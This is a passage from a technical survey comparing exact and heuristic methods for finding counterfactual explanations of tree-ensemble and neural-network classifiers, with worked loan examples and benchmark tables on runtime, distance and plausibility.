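| FICO | 1.0 (63%) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 (17%) |
| Breast Cancer | 1.6 (93%) | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 (2%) |
| Diabetes | 3.2 (79%) | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4.4 (1%) |
| Seeds | 1.9 (79%) | 3.4 | 2.3 | 4.8 (1%) |

On COMPAS and FICO, which have few boxes to miss, the valid answers from all four methods are on average at most 1.3 times as far away as the closest counterfactual. On the other three datasets, feature tweaking, LIRE and DiCE overshoot by more, while EECE stays close to the minimum except on Seeds. The figures for feature tweaking make it look better than it is, because they leave out the people for whom it found nothing. Parmentier and Vidal found larger overshoots for feature tweaking, from 1.4 to 31.7 times the minimum, and it was slower than OCEAN on every dataset where it worked.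 The largest multiple, on Online News, is still a small distance, because the closest counterfactuals there are only about 0.01 away. Even 30 times that is less than a third of one feature's range.

It is less certain how often feature tweaking fails. The table shows a failure rate of 93%, but Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada reported that the method succeeded on all ten of their breast cancer inputs. Their trees were fully grown, but depth probably doesn't explain the difference, because the failure rate in the other study hardly changed between depths 2 and 7. The teams' implementations probably behave differently.

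For one tumour in the breast cancer data, whose nine measurements are grades, the smallest total change that reaches the other class is 8 grades. OCEAN and the counterfactual map both find counterfactuals at this distance, but OCEAN's changes five measurements and the map's changes four. EECE's counterfactual is 9 grades away, LIRE's 10 and DiCE's 12. Feature tweaking proposes a change of 5 grades, which does not alter the forest's classification. When several counterfactuals tie for the smallest distance, as here, the explanation a person receives depends on the software. Parmentier and Vidal argue that optimal counterfactuals are preferable partly because their definition fully determines them, whichever program does the search, but in a tie the definition determines only the distance.

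LIRE's overshoot increases with the size of the forest. Adding trees makes the boxes around the data smaller and more numerous, but LIRE can never store more boxes than there are records. On the diabetes data, its multiple rose from 1.7 with five trees to 2.4 with a hundred. The gap can be far wider with many features. On Spambase, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found that LIRE's counterfactuals were about eleven times as far away as OCEAN's by the L2 distance.

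Some of that gap arises because LIRE only returns points in boxes where real records lie. A fairer comparison would measure LIRE against the closest counterfactual that passes a plausibility test. On Credit Card, that counterfactual was itself nearly 20 times as far away as the closest one found without the test. LIRE also works in some cases where exact methods have not. On a dataset with 2,400 features and a forest of 1,000 trees averaging almost 1,500 leaves each, it took 1.3 seconds, while OCEAN and feature tweaking both ran out of time.

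## Searching in neural networks by gradients and by exact encoding

A forest's output has no slope for a search to follow, so methods such as FOCUS have to smooth its trees first. A neural network doesn't need this step because its output already has a slope, or gradient, almost everywhere. A program can use the network's weights to calculate how the output would respond to a small change in each feature. Doing this for all features at once takes about as much computation as a few ordinary predictions. Most searches in networks follow these gradients and soon find a counterfactual, though not necessarily the closest one. Exact solvers instead encode the network as constraints, much as OCEAN does with a forest. They can prove that a counterfactual is the closest, but so far only for fairly small networks.

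### Training in reverse

To train a network, a program adjusts the weights until the outputs match known answers. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. Their objective is

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the network's numerical output, and y′ is the output the applicant needs. The squared term is zero when the output hits the target, so it pushes the candidate toward the desired decision. The distance d holds the candidate near the original application. The weight λ settles the contest between them. If λ is small, the cheapest choice is to stay close to home and miss the target. The program therefore finds the best x′ for one value of λ, checks the output, raises λ if the output is still too far off, and searches again. (In the version that Artelt and colleagues analysed, λ multiplies the distance, so it would have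 to shrink.)

For each value of λ, the program runs gradient descent. It repeatedly computes the slope of the whole objective with respect to each feature and moves all the features a small step downhill. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a standard algorithm for training networks, and reported that any optimiser able to train the network seemed to work equally well.

For the distance they recommend

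d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a recorded value of feature k and that feature's median. If half of all customers earn within £8,000 of the median income, a rise of £4,000 counts as 0.5. A feature that varies a lot between people is therefore cheap to change, and the L1 form favours changing few features.

Gradient descent handles categorical features badly because it treats them as continuous numbers. On the law school data, where race is recorded as 0 or 1, the plain search produced values such as 0.9, −0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then kept the result closer to the original input. That works for one such feature, but ten yes-or-no features would need 1,024 runs.

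### Following the slope of one unit

Suppose a network has a single hidden unit that outputs max(0, income − 35), with income in thousands of pounds, and the bank approves the loan when this output is at least 2. An applicant earning £30,000 needs an income of £37,000.

Suppose the search starts at an income of 36, with λ = 10 and a target of 2. The unit outputs 1. The slope of the squared term is 2 × 10 × (1 − 2) = −20 and the slope of the distance is +1, so the total is −19 and descent raises the income until the two slopes cancel, at 36.95. The bank would still refuse this application because the output is only 1.95. With λ = 100, the search stops at 36.995. The output always falls short of the target by 1/(2λ), so the target has to be slightly above 2 to produce a valid counterfactual.

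If the search starts at the applicant's real income of 30, the unit outputs 0, as it would at 29 or 31. The slope of the squared term is therefore zero, and raising λ does not change that. The distance is already at its minimum, so the search stays at 30, where the objective is 40, even though it would be 7 at an income of 37.

The usual remedy is to start the search from random points. If the program draws its starting income evenly between 20 and 50, half of the runs begin above 35, and those get close to 37 as long as the steps are small. Real networks have many units, and some are usually active, so a slope of exactly zero in every direction is less common than in this example. Very small slopes are still common, because many networks end with a sigmoid, which converts a raw score into a probability. When the probability of approval is 0.0001, its slope is about a ten-thousandth of the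 slope of the raw score. A search can avoid this by using the raw score instead of the probability.

A gradient search can reach a valid counterfactual that is not the closest one. If the network has a second unit that outputs max(0, 12 − debts), and the bank approves when the two outputs add up to at least 2, the applicant, whose debts are 16, can either raise her income by 7 or cut her debts by 6. A run that starts with a high income and debts above 12 lowers the income to about 37 and stops. At that point the debt unit outputs zero and its slope is zero, so the gradient does not show that cutting debts would be a smaller change. Restarts would soon find the better answer here, but the number of such local minima can grow very quickly with the number of units. For this reason *CONFEX* (2025) classes gradient methods as incomplete, meaning that they may miss a counterfactual that exists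 or return one that is farther away than necessary.

In *DASH*, Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained 60 ReLU networks on four datasets and ran 9,000 searches under three distance measures. Their version of the Wachter search used ten random starts and took a median of 1.6 seconds. It returned a valid counterfactual in 93% of searches, but the counterfactual's distance was within 5% of the shortest found by any of ten methods in only 37.5%. In a quarter of the searches, it either failed or returned a counterfactual at least 4.8 times as far away as the best one. More starts or other settings might narrow the gap.

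The method also tends to change more features than necessary. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications with 23 features, the median counterfactual for the eight-layer networks changed 20 features, and the program could have undone about half of those changes without losing the approval. These counterfactuals were only slightly worse than the best by L1 distance, so the problem would not have been visible from that measure alone.

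Gradient search on a network usually finds a valid counterfactual that changes the input somewhat more than necessary. The benchmark's WatcherCF runs, which pushed every feature toward the edge of its range, are therefore not typical.

### One unit as a mixed-integer program

An exact solver handles the single income unit with one yes-or-no variable, a, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it outputs zero. Let h be the unit's output and let income range from 0 to 100. Then income − 35 lies between −35 and 65, and four rules describe the unit completely:

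h ≥ 0

h ≥ income − 35

h ≤ 65a

h ≤ income − 35 + 35(1 − a)

If a = 0, the third rule forces h to be 0, and the second then requires an income of at most 35. If a = 1, the second and fourth rules together make h equal to income − 35. Approval also requires h ≥ 2, which rules out a = 0 and, with a = 1, means an income of at least 37. The smallest change from 30 is therefore 7. The flat slope at 30 doesn't matter, because the solver doesn't search by moving step by step from one income to the next.

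Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, apply these rules to every hidden unit. The weighted sums between layers are already linear, so they go into the program unchanged. The program can omit a final sigmoid because the raw scores determine the class. For a category such as occupation, the program has one yes-or-no variable per option and requires these variables to add up to 1, which rules out fractional answers.

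The solver works as it does on a forest, and again gets its lower bounds by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. The problem is NP-complete, but how quickly the solver can discard combinations in practice depends on the constants in the rules, which are 65 and 35 here. With those constants, a = 0.04 lets h reach 2 at an income of 30, so the lower bound is zero and cannot rule out any combinations. If the solver has already found that an income of 38 works, it only needs to consider incomes between 22 and 38, and the constants shrink to 3 and 13. Now h ≥ 2 requires a to be at least two-thirds and the income to be at least 32.67, which raises the lower bound to 2.67.

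A narrow enough range removes the variable. For incomes between 26 and 34 the unit always outputs zero, so the solver can replace it with the number 0 and rule out a counterfactual in that range. Mohammadi and colleagues use this in a search called MIP-EXP, which looks for a counterfactual close to the applicant and doubles the distance after each failure. In the example it might try changes of up to 1, then 2, then 4. The income never exceeds 34 in those rounds, so the unit's output is fixed and the solver doesn't need to branch. For changes between 4 and 8 the output can be zero or positive, and the solver finds a counterfactual. The search then repeatedly halves this interval to narrow the distance to 7.

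The amount of computation therefore depends more on the number of undecided units than on the total number of units. Twenty undecided units allow about a million patterns. If the range settles twelve of them, 256 patterns remain.

In deeper layers it is harder to tell which units are settled. The faster method, interval arithmetic, takes the worst case for each unit separately. Mohammadi and colleagues give an example in which two units compute x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, with each input between −1 and 2, and a third unit adds the results. Interval arithmetic bounds this sum between −6 and 6, but it is always 0, because the two worst cases cannot occur together. Their tighter method replaces each ReLU with a loose linear approximation and solves two small optimisation problems per unit, one for its lowest value and one for its highest. This preparation takes longer but leaves fewer units unsettled.

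### How large a network an exact search can handle

Mohammadi and colleagues tested networks with two layers of ten units on Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset, with 500 people in each setting. The older exact method, MACE, relies on a logic solver that could run indefinitely even with only 20 units. It timed out for some people, and under the L2 distance it could not handle Adult or the credit data. MIP-EXP handled both, as did MIP-OBJ, a variant that minimises the distance directly over the whole input range. Under L1, MIP-OBJ was also faster than DiCE's gradient search and found closer counterfactuals. DiCE failed for two of the 500 people on Adult.

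DiCE became faster than the exact methods on larger networks for Adult and the credit data, but its counterfactuals were much further from the original inputs. In theory both exact methods always find a counterfactual, but as the networks for COMPAS grew deeper, MIP-EXP returned one for only 93.7% of people on average and MIP-OBJ for 99.1%. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the failures to numerical errors, which build up when the constraints of one layer feed into the next.

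Exact search is now routine for very small networks. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) trained networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units on 21 datasets and explained 3,755 predictions. The solver finished every one, taking 0.31 seconds on average and 28 seconds at most.

Their search finds a set of features to change rather than the closest counterfactual. It starts with every feature free to change and goes through them one by one. For each, the solver checks whether the class can still change if this feature also keeps its original value. If so, the feature stays fixed from then on. The features still free at the end form a set from which none can be dropped. The search doesn't limit the size of the changes, so a set containing only income would qualify even if the income had to triple.

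These sets had about two features on average. The Wachter search changed about 20 features on the same networks, took 4.2 seconds on average and produced a confirmed counterfactual for 3,357 of the predictions. It was slow partly because it had to run once for every alternative class. Even so, there is little reason to accept a heuristic answer on networks of this size.

The results differ for larger networks. Pal and colleagues ran MIP-EXP on networks with 64 units in each layer, allowing 60 seconds per search on four processor threads. The table shows the results for the L1 distance, with 600 searches in each row.

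| Layers | Counterfactual found | Proved closest | Median time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 81.0% | 46.8% | 60 (the limit) |
| 8 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 60 (the limit) |

These networks are tiny by the standards of current AI, but a realistic size for a bank's table of customer data. An exact answer can nearly always be found within a minute when the network has two layers, but usually not when it has eight.

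The results differ greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. This table is for the eight-layer networks, with every numerical feature scaled from 0 to 1. The last column gives the results for DASH, the heuristic search that Pal and colleagues propose, which found a counterfactual for nearly everyone.

| Dataset | Input values | Found by exact search | Median distance of those | Median distance, DASH |
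|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 87% | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| COMPAS | 13 | 45% | 0.049 | 0.144 |
| HELOC | 23 | 7% | 0.032 | 0.436 |
| Adult | 108 | 2% | 0.017 | 0.694 |

The exact search succeeded mainly for people who were already close to the boundary, as one would expect from a method that widens its range step by step. It can find a counterfactual at a distance of 0.03 while most units are still fixed as on or off, but reaching one at 0.7 requires a range in which many units could be either. MIP-OBJ, which starts with the whole range, succeeded at eight layers in only 2% of cases on Give Me Some Credit and in none on the other three datasets. Computing time and distance are separate difficulties in principle, but with this solver the people whose closest counterfactual is far away are also the ones for whom it is hardest to compute.

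An exact search can also prove that no permitted change would alter a decision, as MIP-EXP did for four combinations of a person and a network. No gradient method can prove this, because a heuristic search may fail even when such a change exists.

Specialised tools for network verification may extend these limits. They solve reachability problems, as MIP-EXP does in each round. If a tool proves that nobody within a distance of 5 from the applicant would get the loan, the closest counterfactual is more than 5 away. Researchers compare such tools every year on standard file formats and equal-cost hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) covers the following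 round. Success in these competitions doesn't directly show that a tool can find closest counterfactuals, because a typical verification problem concerns a small region around one input, where most units are settled, while the search for a refused applicant's counterfactual may have to cover a much wider one.

### Better heuristics

DASH is meant to keep the speed of gradient search without getting stuck. Inside one piece of a ReLU network the output is a linear function of the input, so the program can calculate where it would reach the target. Under L1, the estimated distance is the remaining gap in the output divided by the steepest slope. At an income of 36 in the example, the gap and the slope are both 1, so one step leads to 37. The estimate is exact if the step stays inside the piece. Otherwise it is a reasonable guess, which the program checks.

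DASH also moves one feature at a time. It divides the remaining gap by an upper limit on how fast that feature can change the output, then tries several multiples of the resulting step and both ends of the feature's permitted range. Trying these values gets it past the flat region. The slope is zero at an income of 30, but trying 100 gives an approval, and repeatedly halving the interval leads back to 37. The search keeps up to 16 promising candidates from each round, for at most ten rounds, and evaluates them in batches.

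DASH had a median time of 0.06 seconds. In the 1,071 L1 searches where an exact solver had proved the minimum distance, DASH came within 5% of it 99% of the time, against 77% for the Wachter search. This is strong evidence that DASH gets close to the minimum in the easier cases. No solver finished the far larger number of deep-network searches, so DASH can only be compared with other heuristics there, and how far its distances exceed the minimum is unknown. DASH also runs on networks too large for the exact tests. On a network with more than 100,000 parameters, trained on gene activity in blood cells, it came within 5% of the best known L1 distance in about 71% of searches.

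### When the closest counterfactual is an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The standard demonstration is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but is assigned to a different class by a network. DeepFool, a well-known method for producing such images, looks for the smallest change that alters the classification. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name".

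Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a network's score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1 and a weight of 1 or −1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score is invisible, but it raises the score by 7.84. The same change to a loan form with ten features would raise the score by only 0.1. A ReLU network is a weighted sum only within each of its pieces, but there too, small changes can add up to more when the network has more inputs.

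Wachter and colleagues note two ways in which adversarial examples differ in practice from counterfactual explanations. Work on adversarial examples mostly uses distances that favour tiny changes to many inputs, rather than the large changes to a few inputs that a person would want. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that whether a counterfactual comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original.

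This means that a counterfactual can be easy to find without being useful. If a network has a narrow region of approvals next to an applicant, an exact solver is bound to return a point in it. The result is correct, but it tells the applicant only that some odd combination of trivial changes would have got her the loan, not how to become a better risk. The region may also vanish when the bank retrains its model. Such a result can still help her contest the decision, which Wachter and colleagues also want explanations to do, because proof that a trivial change would have reversed a refusal is good evidence that the refusal was arbitrary.

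In the comparison by Pal and colleagues, the results of several attack methods depend almost entirely on the constraints. On images of handwritten digits, where any pixel may change, FAB came within 5% of the best known distance in at least 97% of searches, compared with between 45% and 61% for DASH. On the four tabular datasets, FAB's counterfactuals met all the requirements in only a third of searches. DeepFool changed the class in at least 90% of searches on every dataset, but only 11% of its results were valid, because it altered fixed features or mixed categories. Attack methods are excellent for finding the nearest point across a network's boundary, but much of the extra work in a counterfactual search comes from requiring that the point describe a person who could exist.

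Keeping features fixed and categories valid doesn't guarantee a realistic counterfactual. On Adult with eight layers, the median DASH counterfactual had none of its five nearest training records in the desired class, while on Give Me Some Credit it had four. The Adult figure is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the counterfactuals are meaningless, because a point just across a decision boundary will naturally have neighbours on the other side.

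An exact encoding can take a plausibility requirement as one more set of constraints. Maragno, Röber and Birbil (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning*, require the counterfactual to be a weighted average of real records from the desired class:

x′ = Σ w_i x_i, with every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1

These rules are linear, so they add no yes-or-no variables. They keep x′ inside the region that the approved records span, and an optional margin lets it stray slightly outside. In a demonstration on German Credit with a linear model, the unconstrained search proposed a negative loan amount. With added rules about which features could change, one suggestion was to change the applicant's age. The averaging rule produced more sensible combinations but required more and larger changes. The rule is still loose, because an average of two very different customers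 may resemble neither. If the rules are too strict, no counterfactual may remain.

### Networks trained to supply their own counterfactuals

Every method so far starts from a network that is already trained. A bank that can choose how to train its network can prepare for counterfactuals during training.

Marszalek, Movsum-zada and colleagues (2025), in *HyConEx*, train a network that returns a decision and a counterfactual together. For each applicant, the network outputs a small table of weights, W, with one row per class. The rows serve as a linear model that scores the classes for this applicant. The same rows also give the counterfactuals, since the one for class m is

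x′ = x − W_m

For an applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 16, a row of −7 and 0 would mean raising the income to 37 and leaving the debts unchanged. This does not work automatically, so training has to enforce it. Besides the usual penalty for wrong decisions, training penalizes x′ for not belonging to class m, for its distance from x, and for being too unlikely under a separate model of the data's density.

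Marszalek and colleagues removed these penalties in turn on HELOC. Without the distance and density terms, every counterfactual was valid, but the average L1 distance was 6.39 and none was plausible, meaning none lay where the data are denser than at the median training record. The distance term alone brought the average down to 0.098, with 39% plausible. With all the terms, 60% were plausible, but the average distance was 0.416, about four times that with the distance term alone.

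Searching with HyConEx takes almost no time, because the network produces the counterfactual along with the prediction. HyConEx processed HELOC in 0.019 seconds, while the Wachter search took about 26,400 seconds, or more than seven hours, on the same network. The Wachter counterfactuals were slightly closer on average, at a distance of 0.345, but only 3% of them were plausible. The prototype method found valid counterfactuals at 0.027, so those from both HyConEx and Wachter were far from the closest. These times leave out the extra training that HyConEx requires, which the bank does only once. HyConEx also doesn't guarantee valid counterfactuals. On HELOC, 0.3% were invalid, though running the network once more on x′ would detect them.

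The figures reported by Marszalek and colleagues suggest that HyConEx loses a little accuracy in exchange for its added ability, although they conclude that it does not. They use AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. HyConEx scored lower than TabResNet, the kind of network on which it is built, on 13 of 18 datasets, higher on four and the same on one. HyConEx averaged 0.910 and TabResNet 0.921. The gap was wider on Adult, at 0.872 against 0.915. A bank might well accept that loss in exchange for instant explanations, but it would matter on a large loan book.

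In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and van Deursen (2026) keep the search as a separate step but train the model so that the search finds better counterfactuals. During training they generate counterfactuals for the current model, compare them with plausible and actionable ones, and adjust the model to reduce the difference. They report that the trained models yield better explanations and also resist adversarial examples better. The two gains are related, because when trivial changes no longer flip a decision, a search has fewer meaningless counterfactuals to find. The closest counterfactual may well be further away than before. Like HyConEx, the method cannot help with a network that the bank has already trained and does not want to replace.

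## Exact methods run on several types of model

OCEAN handles only tree ensembles and MIP-EXP only networks, so their published times come from different data, hardware and solvers as well as different models. Three research groups have each applied one exact framework to several types of model on the same datasets. In one study, searching networks took up to 600 times as long as searching forests, but in the other two, tree ensembles were usually slower to search.

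### MACE and its yes-or-no questions

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) presents MACE, a method built on a logic solver. A logic solver is a program that takes a list of conditions and either returns values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. MACE gives the solver three conditions: the model must assign the altered input to the desired class, the altered input must lie within a distance δ of the original, and it must respect constraints such as a fixed age.

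The condition for the model describes how the model computes its answer. The loan tree from earlier becomes "income is above 40, or income is at most 40 and debts are at most 8". For a forest, the condition includes every tree and a comparison of the class totals. For a ReLU network, it includes a statement for each unit that the unit outputs either its weighted sum or zero. MACE covers all these types because it can translate any model that a programmer could write as a short program without open-ended loops.

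Each call to the solver determines only whether a counterfactual exists within one distance δ, so MACE repeatedly halves the range in which the smallest distance could lie. Suppose income and debts both range from 0 to 100, and the distance is the average change as a share of those ranges. The applicant's closest counterfactual, cutting debts from 16 to 8, is 0.04 away. The solver finds a counterfactual within 0.5, then within 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. It then proves that none exists within 0.031, finds one within 0.047, and proves that none exists within 0.039. After these seven calls, the smallest distance must lie between 0.039 and 0.047. Ten calls would narrow the gap to 0.001, and seventeen to 0.00001.

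Karimi and colleagues explained 500 unfavourable decisions for each model on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of credit card customers. The models were a decision tree, a random forest, a logistic regression and a network with two hidden layers of ten units. MACE found a counterfactual for everyone. Feature tweaking, a heuristic they modified to return valid types of data, succeeded for nobody on Adult, but for 68% of the credit customers with the single tree and 99% with the forest. It probably did better with the forest, the larger model, because each tree supplies candidates.

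MACE's counterfactuals were closer than the nearest known record in the desired class, but how much closer depended mainly on the dataset. On Adult, the average reduction in L1 distance was 81% for the tree, 82% for the forest and 93% for the other two models. On COMPAS, which has only five features, it was between 3% and 6% for all four. Each percentage compares distances within one model, so we can't use them to tell whether the closest counterfactual is further away in a network than in a tree.

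On the credit data, tightening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.00001 raised the tree's reduction from 66% to 96%, so many of the closest counterfactuals must have been less than a thousandth of the maximum distance away. Karimi and colleagues warn that applicants may not trust an explanation in which a difference of a few dollars reverses a refusal, although the fault would lie in the model's decision boundary. Constraints can increase the distance. In the forest trained on the Adult data, a fifth of the closest L1 counterfactuals changed the person's age, and forbidding changes to age roughly doubled the distance for those people.

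### Nine hours for twenty units

These are MACE's average times in seconds for the L1 distance, with a tolerance of 0.001:

| Model | Adult | Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.6 | 10.6 | 0.3 |
| Decision tree | 9.6 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Random forest | 55.8 | 40.8 | 10.8 |
| Neural network | 34,101 | 3,304 | 180 |

Finding a counterfactual for the network on Adult takes an average of nine and a half hours per person, though the network has only 20 hidden units. (The paper's text gives three hours as the upper end for networks, but its table lists an average of more than twelve hours at the finest tolerance.) The times also vary widely between people. On the credit data, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so a minority of very hard cases probably accounts for much of the average.

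MACE took ten seconds on a single decision tree, while the leaf-by-leaf search took 0.13 seconds on a tree for the same dataset, so most of MACE's time there must come from its general-purpose method. The table's times therefore don't measure only the difficulty of each type of model, even though they rank the models in the order most people would expect, with the decision tree easy and the neural network almost infeasible.

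The same is true of the network. In one of their methods, Mohammadi and colleagues kept MACE's solver but first deleted the either-or statement for every unit that is always on or always off for inputs near the person. This hybrid and their mixed-integer programs were both much faster than MACE on networks of the same size, and found counterfactuals at similar distances. The comparison may understate the gain, because it leaves out people for whom at least one method timed out.

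Later solvers are also much faster than MACE on forests. Khouna and colleagues ranked MACE against CPCF, OCEAN and MaxSAT in 3,380 comparisons across different tree ensembles, settings and ways of measuring time. MACE ranked first in one, which they discarded as an outlier. Its times are now mostly of historical interest, but the method showed that one exact procedure could work on very different types of model.

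### Regions instead of points

A closest counterfactual lies right at the edge of the approved region, so an applicant who misses the target slightly may be refused again. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023), look for the closest point with some room around it:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′ + s) = y′ for every s with ‖s‖ ≤ ρ

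Here s is a deviation from the advice and ρ is the largest deviation allowed. If ρ limits the change in each feature separately, the permitted deviations form a box, so the applicant can choose any value within an interval for each feature.

A box contains infinitely many points, so the method alternates between two smaller problems. The master problem finds the closest point that remains approved under a short list of deviations. The list starts with only "no deviation", so the first answer is the ordinary closest counterfactual. The adversarial problem then looks for the deviation that moves this point furthest into the refused region. The method adds that deviation to the list and repeats both steps until no permitted deviation leads to a refusal.

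In the loan tree with ρ = 1, the first answer is to cut debts to 8. Solving the adversarial problem shows that debts of 9 would bring a refusal, so solving the master problem again lowers the target to 7. The distance rises from 8 to 9, but the loan is now approved for any deviation of up to 1, that is, for any debts from 6 to 8 and any income from 29 to 31.

Trees need a modification that networks do not. Every refused application in one leaf has the same score, so debts of 9 and 8.01 are equally good solutions to the adversarial problem. If the solver kept returning points barely across the threshold, the target could move toward 7 in ever smaller steps without reaching it. Maragno and colleagues therefore replace the score inside each refusing leaf with one that falls as a point gets further from the leaf's edges. A ReLU network's output is already continuous, which is enough for their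 proof that the procedure ends.

The experiments used 20 inputs from each of three datasets, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1 and a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. The table gives results for boxes with ρ = 0.05 on two of the datasets: Diabetes, which has 8 features, and Ionosphere, a set of radar measurements with 34 features. Each cell shows the average time in seconds, the average number of rounds and the number of searches that ran out of time. The averages cover only the searches that finished.

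| Model | Diabetes | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 3 | 1.1 / 1.6 / 0 | 1.0 / 1.3 / 0 |
| Tree of depth 10 | 8.8 / 4.5 / 0 | 3.7 / 3.0 / 0 |
| Forest, 10 trees | 14.7 / 8.4 / 0 | 7.4 / 5.2 / 0 |
| Forest, 100 trees | 453.7 / 15.4 / 13 | 156.5 / 5.8 / 16 |
| Boosted, 100 trees | none finished / 20 | 537.1 / 15.0 / 17 |
| Network, one layer of 10 | 1.0 / 1.2 / 0 | 3.0 / 3.0 / 0 |
| Network, three layers of 10 | 2.0 / 1.7 / 0 | 229.7 / 4.9 / 10 |
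| Network, one layer of 50 | 1.8 / 1.4 / 0 | 19.1 / 2.4 / 1 |
| Network, one layer of 100 | 5.9 / 1.8 / 0 | 289.6 / 2.7 / 10 |

On the Diabetes dataset, these results reverse MACE's ranking. The search took 6 seconds on the largest network and never ran out of time, but on the largest forest it failed to finish for 13 of the 20 patients. The forest's trees were shallow, with a maximum depth of 3.

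The number of rounds accounts for part of the difference. A forest's boundary has many small steps, so a box that avoids one cell classified as a refusal often overlaps another, and each overlap requires another round. A network's boundary tends to be smoother, and one or two deviations are usually enough. Extra rounds take a lot of computation because the master problem contains a separate copy of the model's variables for every deviation on the list. After ten rounds, a forest of 100 trees makes the problem as large as 1,000 trees would. For a boosted model on Diabetes, Maragno and colleagues found that the time needed to solve the master problem grew exponentially from round to round, while the adversarial problem stayed quick to solve.

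They conclude that search time depends mainly on the complexity of the model and much less on the number of features. That fits the results for tree ensembles but not for networks. Searching a network with three layers of ten units took 1.5 seconds on a dataset with 4 features and 2.0 seconds on Diabetes, but on Ionosphere it took 230 seconds and failed to finish for half the inputs. On Ionosphere, this network was also harder to search than one with a single layer of 50 units, which is consistent with the difficulty that exact methods have with deeper networks.

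When the method runs out of time, it can still return the best point it has found. These points tolerated deviations of 0.029 on average for the large Ionosphere forest, more than half the tolerance requested, but essentially none for the network with 100 units.

For a single tree, a faster method is to require the whole box to fit inside one leaf. Its running time does not increase with ρ. But the box cannot straddle two approving leaves, so the counterfactual is further away than necessary, and the extra distance grows with ρ.

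### A guarantee with some features left free

Ignatiev and colleagues offer a different kind of region. Their method first searches for a set of features to change, as described earlier for networks. It then works out which of the remaining features the person must leave alone and which no longer matter. They call the result a conjunctive counterfactual explanation.

Their example has three yes-or-no features and can be recast as a loan decision. Suppose a bank approves anyone who owns a house or has both a steady job and a guarantor. It refuses an applicant who has a job but no guarantor and no house. One explanation is that the applicant will be approved if they keep their job and find a guarantor, whether or not they own a house. Another is that they will be approved if they buy a house, with or without a job or a guarantor.

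To get the first explanation, the method starts from the approved application with a job, a guarantor and no house. It uses the solver to check whether losing the job or buying a house could bring back the refusal. Only losing the job could, so the job has to stay and the house feature is free. The method doesn't need to test the guarantor. If the approval held without one, the applicant would not have needed to change that feature, and the first half of the method would have removed it from the set.

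The experiment also used boosted trees trained with XGBoost, on the same 21 datasets and 3,755 inputs as the small ReLU networks described earlier. The trees and networks had test accuracies within five percentage points of each other on 17 of the datasets. Ignatiev and colleagues compared their method with three that return a single point, and the table shows averages for each.

| Method | Trees: success | Features changed | Seconds | Networks: success | Features changed | Seconds |
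|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 100% | 1.97 | 2.10 | 100% | 2.06 | 0.31 |
| DiCE | 99.97% | 2.31 | 0.48 | 100% | 2.08 | 0.41 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.51 | 5.52 | 98.3% | 9.84 | 27.55 |
| Wachter | 92.2% | 20.59 | 41.13 | 89.4% | 20.12 | 4.16 |

The exact search changed an average of about two features in both types of model, with a median of one. The networks needed more changes than the trees on nine datasets, fewer on ten and the same number on two. The gap was large on some datasets. On Promoters, a set of DNA sequences, the trees needed an average of 1.0 changes and the network 6.1, but the boosted model used only one of the 58 features. On Sonar, the trees needed 4.3 and the network 2.1. These results give no evidence that networks generally require more changes than tree ensembles.

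Growing Spheres, by contrast, changed almost three times as many features in the networks as in the trees. The exact search found explanations for the same networks that changed far fewer features, so the extra changes came largely from how Growing Spheres searches. The same probably applies to the benchmark by Chou and colleagues, where Growing Spheres also changed more features in the network than in the forest.

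However, the number of changed features is not a distance, and the exact method does not always find the smallest possible set. DiCE's average for the networks is nearly the same as the exact method's, and on Promoters its sets averaged 4.2 features, compared with 6.1 for the exact method.

Finding every counterfactual that changes the fewest features would take far more computation. Ignatiev and colleagues tried this for the boosted trees, treating all values between two thresholds as one value. One input had 17,697 such counterfactuals, and 428 searches reached the five-minute limit. They did not try it for the networks, where the number of such counterfactuals can be infinite.

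The guarantee covered more for the boosted trees than for the networks. On average, 58% of the features were free in the trees, compared with 17% in the networks. In 22% of the network explanations, no feature was free, so the guarantee covered only a single point. The difference is partly because a tree ensemble may never test some features, which makes them automatically free, but even among the features the trees did use, 49% were free. A network usually gives every feature some weight, and moving any one feature across its whole range can reverse the decision.

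Many of the network's counterfactuals also lay almost exactly on the decision boundary. An optional step changes the same features by different amounts to move the counterfactual further into the desired class. This step raised the free share to 22% and took 4 milliseconds on average.

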